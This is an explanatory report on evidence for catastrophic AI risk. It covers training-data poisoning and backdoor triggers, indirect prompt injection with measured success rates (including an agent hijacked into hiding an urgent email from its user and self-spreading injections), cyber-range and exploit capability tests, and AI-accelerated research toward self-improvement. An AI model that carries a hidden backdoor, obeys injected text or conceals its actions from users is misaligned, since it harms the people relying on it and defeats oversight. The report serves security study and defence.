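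Some changes would be more informative. If AI were moving from helping workers to replacing them, the gap would probably spread from people in their early twenties to experienced staff, and companies would increase output without hiring. Labour's share of GDP would fall well below 60 per cent, where it has stayed for a century. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. These figures could reveal a loss of human influence while incomes were still rising.

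Such measures would give warning of a gradual loss of power, which has to show up in payrolls and company accounts, but little or no warning of a rapid takeover or an engineered virus, which could happen without any earlier change in employment.

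## Security research on attacks against chatbots

An attacker could cause a sudden catastrophe by taking control of a chatbot that many people already rely on, even if the chatbot itself does not seek power. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) traces security problems to both of the features behind the warnings. Chatbots are trained on far more text than developers can check, and conversations in ordinary language can go wrong in ways that interactions with most computer systems do not.

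### Poisoned and leaked training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in the training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Developers who test the model without the trigger will not detect the backdoor.

Anyone can publish on the web, and Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If attacks required a fixed share, size would protect a model, because larger models learn from more text and the attacker would need an unrealistic amount of it.

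Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). They trained the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

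Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

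The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They gave an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also poisoned the later training of a Meta chatbot so that it complied with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

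A chatbot that writes gibberish is a nuisance, but a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging software on cue, might require many more poisoned documents. Frontier models are also probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly's team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a network into a chatbot, and the German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. The researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developers' filters. Those filters would probably catch many pages of random tokens but might miss a subtler poison.

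Chatbots can also leak their training data. Training rewards a network for predicting text exactly, so it may memorise passages, including passwords or confidential documents included by mistake. An attacker can try to extract them with carefully written prompts. Pinacho-Davidson's team tests for such leaks by giving a chatbot a sentence with a gap and checking whether it fills in the missing text. An attacker who didn't know what to look for would typically have to try huge numbers of prompts. Leaks can seriously harm the people whose data they expose, but they could contribute to a catastrophe only if a leaked secret still gave access to something important.

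### Why a chatbot may obey the text it reads

A chatbot receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email the task involves as a single sequence of tokens. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer than the web page, but doesn't guarantee it. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction when it should only treat it as material to work on.

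The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023 Kai Greshake and his co-authors described the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves malicious text somewhere a chatbot will later read it. The user can ask an innocent question and never see that text. NIST, the American standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type SQL that makes the database reveal or change its contents. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

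LLMs have no equivalent, because the network processes both instructions and data as tokens, with no built-in difference between them. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI admitted the same possibility that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications. A candidate could hide an instruction in a CV that tells the LLM to approve it. If the LLM can only give scores, the worst result is an undeserved interview. If it can also open personnel files and send email, the same trick might expose every employee's records. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the LLM can use.

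Attackers can also put instructions into the tools that people install for their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study in which the company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the agent "skills" (sets of instructions for particular tasks) that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool, while none ran code on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code could miss them. These figures cover only flagged skills, so they don't show how common the problem is among all skills.

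### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's email for urgent messages, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

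About one attempt in 31 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on this kind of attack. However, a hijack the user would have noticed usually counted as a failure, and real attackers can do damage without staying hidden.

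Real attackers can also try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 worked 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.953^100, or 99 per cent. The lower observed rate suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently and is much weaker against others, so a low average success rate can include scenarios in which an attack nearly always works.

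The table also includes later figures for Anthropic's models from VentureBeat and The Decoder, and results from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tests used different scenarios, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
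|---|---|---|
| 13 models in the public contest | 1 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
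| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The best models have improved. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded almost every time, so an organisation's risk depends heavily on which model it chooses. Comparing models was difficult before the tracker. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of task, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

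A result of zero covers only the attacks in the test. Dziemian's team points out that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of zero. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes one reason defences may be weaker than expected. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks. Training on the 7,132 attacks found by one tool produced a weaker defence than training on the 4,282 found by the other. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked 19 of 40 difficult tasks after training on the larger set and 11 of 40 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think many of the 7,132 attacks were the same trick in different words.

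They then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still hijacked the agent on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

### What would turn a flaw into a catastrophe?

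Hijacking one person's email assistant harms that person and perhaps their employer. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to hijack a great many agents at once, or one that controls something dangerous, before people could react.

Dependence on a few models makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose 1,000 organisations each face a 2 per cent chance of a hijacking this year. If their systems are unrelated, the chance that all 1,000 are hijacked is practically zero. If they all use one model and the danger is a single flaw in it, there could be a 2 per cent chance that all of them are hijacked together. The expected number of hijacked organisations is 20 in both cases. Shared software can also cause simultaneous failures without an attack, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

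Buying models from different developers gives only partial protection, because some attacks work on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks carry over from one model to another. But participants in the contest could adapt a successful attack for the next model, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. The contest also produced 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that worked on none of the models with private parameters. Organisations that use the same model may also give it very different permissions, so the same injection could empty an account at one company and do nothing at another.

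Speed matters most if an attack can spread by itself. Dziemian's team cites research from 2024 on prompt injections that pass from agent to agent like a computer worm. Suppose one agent is hijacked, and each hijacked agent sends the malicious text to 100 others. If 2 per cent of them obey it, each hijacked agent produces two more, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. If only 0.5 per cent obey, each produces an average of 0.5 more, and the outbreak soon dies out. Modest improvements in resistance could therefore prevent an epidemic even if some individual attacks still succeeded. The outcome would also depend on how many agents can contact one another, which nobody has measured across the economy.

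### Khlaaf's warning about nuclear power

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety specialist at OpenAI, warned in November 2026 that using AI models to operate nuclear systems would be extremely unsafe and could cause catastrophic failures. She made the comments to WIRED, and Mediafax relayed them. She considers much of the talk about extinction unsupported by measurable evidence. According to the AI Now Institute, she points to the field of risk assessment, which already has rigorous standards and methods.

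Some officials want AI to run nuclear plants. 404 Media reports that Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy, presenting at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium, estimated "human intervention during normal operations" at less than 5 per cent. He also described software that monitors a plant's data and recommends action. A person would still make the decision, but operators who approve nearly every recommendation may stop checking them.

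The AI Now Institute notes that Khlaaf and the engineer Sofia Guerra both support nuclear power but fear that LLMs and rushed licences will weaken the procedures that make it safe. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines the use of generative AI in licensing and its risks to nuclear safety and security. An LLM that drafts safety documents could introduce a dangerous error even if it is not connected to a reactor.

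Her warning is about unreliable systems in general, so it would apply even if nobody attacked them. The 2011 accident at Fukushima displaced more than 100,000 people and cost far more than the billion-dollar threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Another accident on that scale would meet that definition but would come nowhere near causing human extinction.

### Can ordinary security engineering limit the damage?

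Even if an LLM will always be open to manipulation, the software around it can refuse to carry out dangerous actions. David C recommends fixed rules that don't rely on an LLM's judgement. One approach is to reduce an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't make payments, because the stranger isn't allowed to make them. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich have proposed a design that plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, so that text it reads later can't add new ones. David C says an LLM may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high.

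A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is normally separate from the system that runs the plant, so hijacking the plant's controls would not disable the shutdown system. This separation is a good answer to the simplest version of the nuclear scenario, but a weaker one to Khlaaf and Guerra's concern about licensing, because an error in a safety assessment could leave a flaw in the shutdown system itself.

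Restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent every harmful action. The email agent in Gray Swan's contest needed permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker misused that permission. Restrictions also make agents less useful, so companies have a reason to relax them.

Programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection long before most websites were safe from it. David C notes that the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and that another decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches from careless use of generative AI. Society could bear the harm from leaked customer records while companies learned from them, but learning from breaches would be far more dangerous with agents that control power stations.

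## Tests of what the models can do

The harm a hijacked or misaligned agent could do depends on its abilities, which researchers measure with capability tests. They give a model a task and the tools it needs, tell it to do its best, and score the result. Output varies between attempts, so they usually repeat each task several times.

Passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failing one. A model that breaks into a practice server can break into similar servers, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. A pass can still mislead if the answer was in the training data (called contamination) or if the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

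### Long tasks

A takeover, and many kinds of misuse, would require an agent that can keep working towards a goal through many steps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the best-known measure of this ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

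METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. It can be written as

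p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR originally estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. If b is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, GPT-5 would have an 82 per cent chance of completing a 30-minute task (137/167) and a 22 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one (137/617). It would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 34 minutes or less, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

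A 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's approximate figures for some well-known models. GPT-5's horizon is longer here because METR later re-estimated it on a larger set of tasks.

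| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

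The last figure is very uncertain. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Any value in that interval gives a doubling time since GPT-4 of between 3.5 and 5.6 months, so the long trend is fairly secure. But as Lee points out, nobody can tell from these data whether progress really sped up in early 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

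The scale itself is flawed for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so METR's chart probably exaggerates how much models improved in those years. This flaw doesn't explain the later rise to 12 hours.

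Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR concedes that its testers probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. If all the human times were three times too long, a 12-hour horizon would really be 4 hours, but the doubling time would be the same. The sample is therefore a bigger problem for measuring what a model can do today than for estimating how fast models improve.

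On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set and others that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did much worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

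### Hacking

Hacking is easier to score than most abilities because a break-in either works or fails. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too powerful for general release. Some were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker has to find a piece of text hidden on a protected system. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises.

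The harder test was a cyber range, a network built for practising attacks. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company's network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

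If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, 3 completions in 10 would mean a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and 6 in 10 would mean 98.4 per cent. A small improvement in reliability could double the number of complete takeovers. But with only ten attempts per model, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one about 13 per cent of the time by chance. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

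AISI has also estimated how fast AI models' cyber capabilities are growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI doesn't know whether this was a one-time jump.

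Unlike a well-defended company's network, AISI's simulated network had nobody monitoring it or fighting back. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the networks were vulnerable, and that AISI had told the model to attack and given it network access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

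Suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and stops the attack when it does. An attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32), so a model that completes 6 of 10 undefended attacks would complete about 12 per cent of defended ones. That would help each company a great deal, but it would be less reassuring for society, because an attacker who tried a thousand companies with such defences would still take over more than a hundred, and many organisations are less well defended.

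OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra used harder targets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

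Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included material from the test, so it built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which training data can't easily explain. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

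This evidence avoids some weaknesses of a cyber range, because people really use such software and it had its normal protections. But a browser doesn't have a security team watching it, and breaking into one computer is only the first step in attacking an organisation. It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI also set the threshold itself and decided that its own model had met it. The "Critical" designation is good advertising for a security product, but it also delayed Astra and required OpenAI to restrict access, which gave the company some reason not to exaggerate.

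OpenAI obtained these results with special access, and the version most customers use has stricter safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, so a persistent attacker might still succeed. The NotPetya malware, which human hackers released in 2017, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. A model with Astra's abilities could plausibly help someone carry out a similar attack, but causing human extinction would require much more than working malware.

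### Biology

Tests in biology are further removed from the harm they are meant to predict. Researchers can't ask a model to help make a real weapon and see whether it works, so they test its knowledge instead. Early tests used textbook-style multiple-choice questions, which models soon answered well. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, is more practical. It has 322 questions about problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed, and they are hard to answer with a web search.

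Virologists with internet access scored 22 per cent on average on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. This weakens the old reassurance that a would-be attacker could find recipes online but not the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pass on to one another.

However, somebody had already identified the problem in every question and described or photographed the relevant details. A novice might not notice that anything had gone wrong, and would still need manual skill, equipment and a sample of the virus after getting a correct explanation. Researchers have since run a randomised laboratory trial to measure how much a chatbot helps novices. Good advice might help skilled people more, because they have less trouble with the manual work.

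Anthropic takes account of this difference by judging its own models against two thresholds, one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds, which could be worse than anything in nature. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

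Those two statements differ only slightly. Whether a model that helps a capable team has crossed the threshold depends on how new the weapon would be and how much of the team's success is due to the model. Neither is easy to measure, and Anthropic both defined the thresholds and judged whether the model had crossed them. These abilities are most likely to contribute to millions of deaths through a virus, so an outside check would be most valuable here.

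### AI research

Baum said he would be much more concerned if AI systems came to do most AI research. If they do, all their other dangerous abilities may arrive sooner. They might also begin recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965, where each system designs a better successor.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It calculated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index does not measure how much faster the work goes. Claude could lead this much of it without speeding it up, if people would have finished it just as quickly.

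The speed of progress matters more, and Anthropic has set a threshold for it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading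 indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. It said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

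METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

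Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

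METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If so, without AI Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Those inputs need not be training compute, so their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's view on compute, but it makes the 80 per cent estimate look less certain.

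Outsiders can't settle the question because they haven't seen the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR's access still makes its assessment considerably better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

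Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, research as a whole could go much less than 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 2.0. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the figure would rise only to 2.2. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic had reached it by June, when people could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over more of the remaining work, which probably includes choosing what to study and judging whether the results are good. In METR's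 November tests, models were weak at that kind of work.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and that Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. But research that has sped up won't necessarily keep speeding up. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of research, development takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, and any number of generations could fit into two years. If each requires twice as much research as the last, every generation takes 12 months. If each requires three times as much, development time grows from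 12 months to 18 and then 27. Progress therefore depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find as well as on how much AI helps. The public can't judge this well from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

An independent experiment from July 2026 suggests that judgement is still an obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers after reading them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar. The experiment covered only two projects, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models for internal use. But it helps explain how Claude can lead a quarter of the work, according to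 an index, while people at the company still make the most important contributions.

### Do the tests overstate what models can do?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus called METR's chart a flawed use of carefully collected data. He mainly objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. One of METR's tasks, a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took human experts nearly 24 hours on average. Another task might take people just as long for reasons that make it much harder or easier for a model, so success on 24-hour programming tasks may not predict success on 24-hour tasks in law or nursing.

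METR largely agrees with Marcus about this. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that models do worse on messier ones, and that it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Marcus was also objecting to people on social media who predicted that AI would handle most messy one-hour tasks within a year. The models' later success on long programming tasks doesn't refute him, because those tasks aren't messy.

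Naam bases his criticism on figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. He calculates that the models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's published figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates that extrapolate METR's chart from general capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

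If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam replies that they are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October, and that the gap is widening. This is the strongest part of his case, but researchers who see a model succeed at easy work will start to give it harder work of the same length, so the success rate may stay flat while the model improves. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem but is less realistic.

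Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems whose solutions a computer can check, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is promising. If so, benchmarks will tend to make progress look broader than it is, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train for.

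That is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers or managers, and it weakens the case for rapid self-improvement. It is much less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can check automatically whether a break-in worked. An agent that fails half its assignments may also be useless to a company but still useful to a criminal, who can have it try one network after another.

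## Randomised trials with human participants

Most capability tests score the model alone, so they can't show how much it helps the person using it. To measure that uplift, researchers have to give a chatbot to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do.

If people chose their own group, the keener or more skilled ones might pick the chatbot and do better for reasons unrelated to it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot. The groups will then tend to be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, so researchers can estimate

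effect of access = average result with the chatbot − average result without it

Chance can still affect the results, because one group may happen to contain more talented people. This effect shrinks as the groups get larger and is greatest when very few people succeed in either group.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The trial took place in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three are the core of the process for making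 a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had web access with chatbots blocked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, paid for part of the trial, but the researchers had registered their main comparison before it began.

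That comparison was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2 per cent with chatbots (four of 77 people) and 6.6 per cent without (five people). If two more chatbot users had finished, their group would have had the higher rate. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

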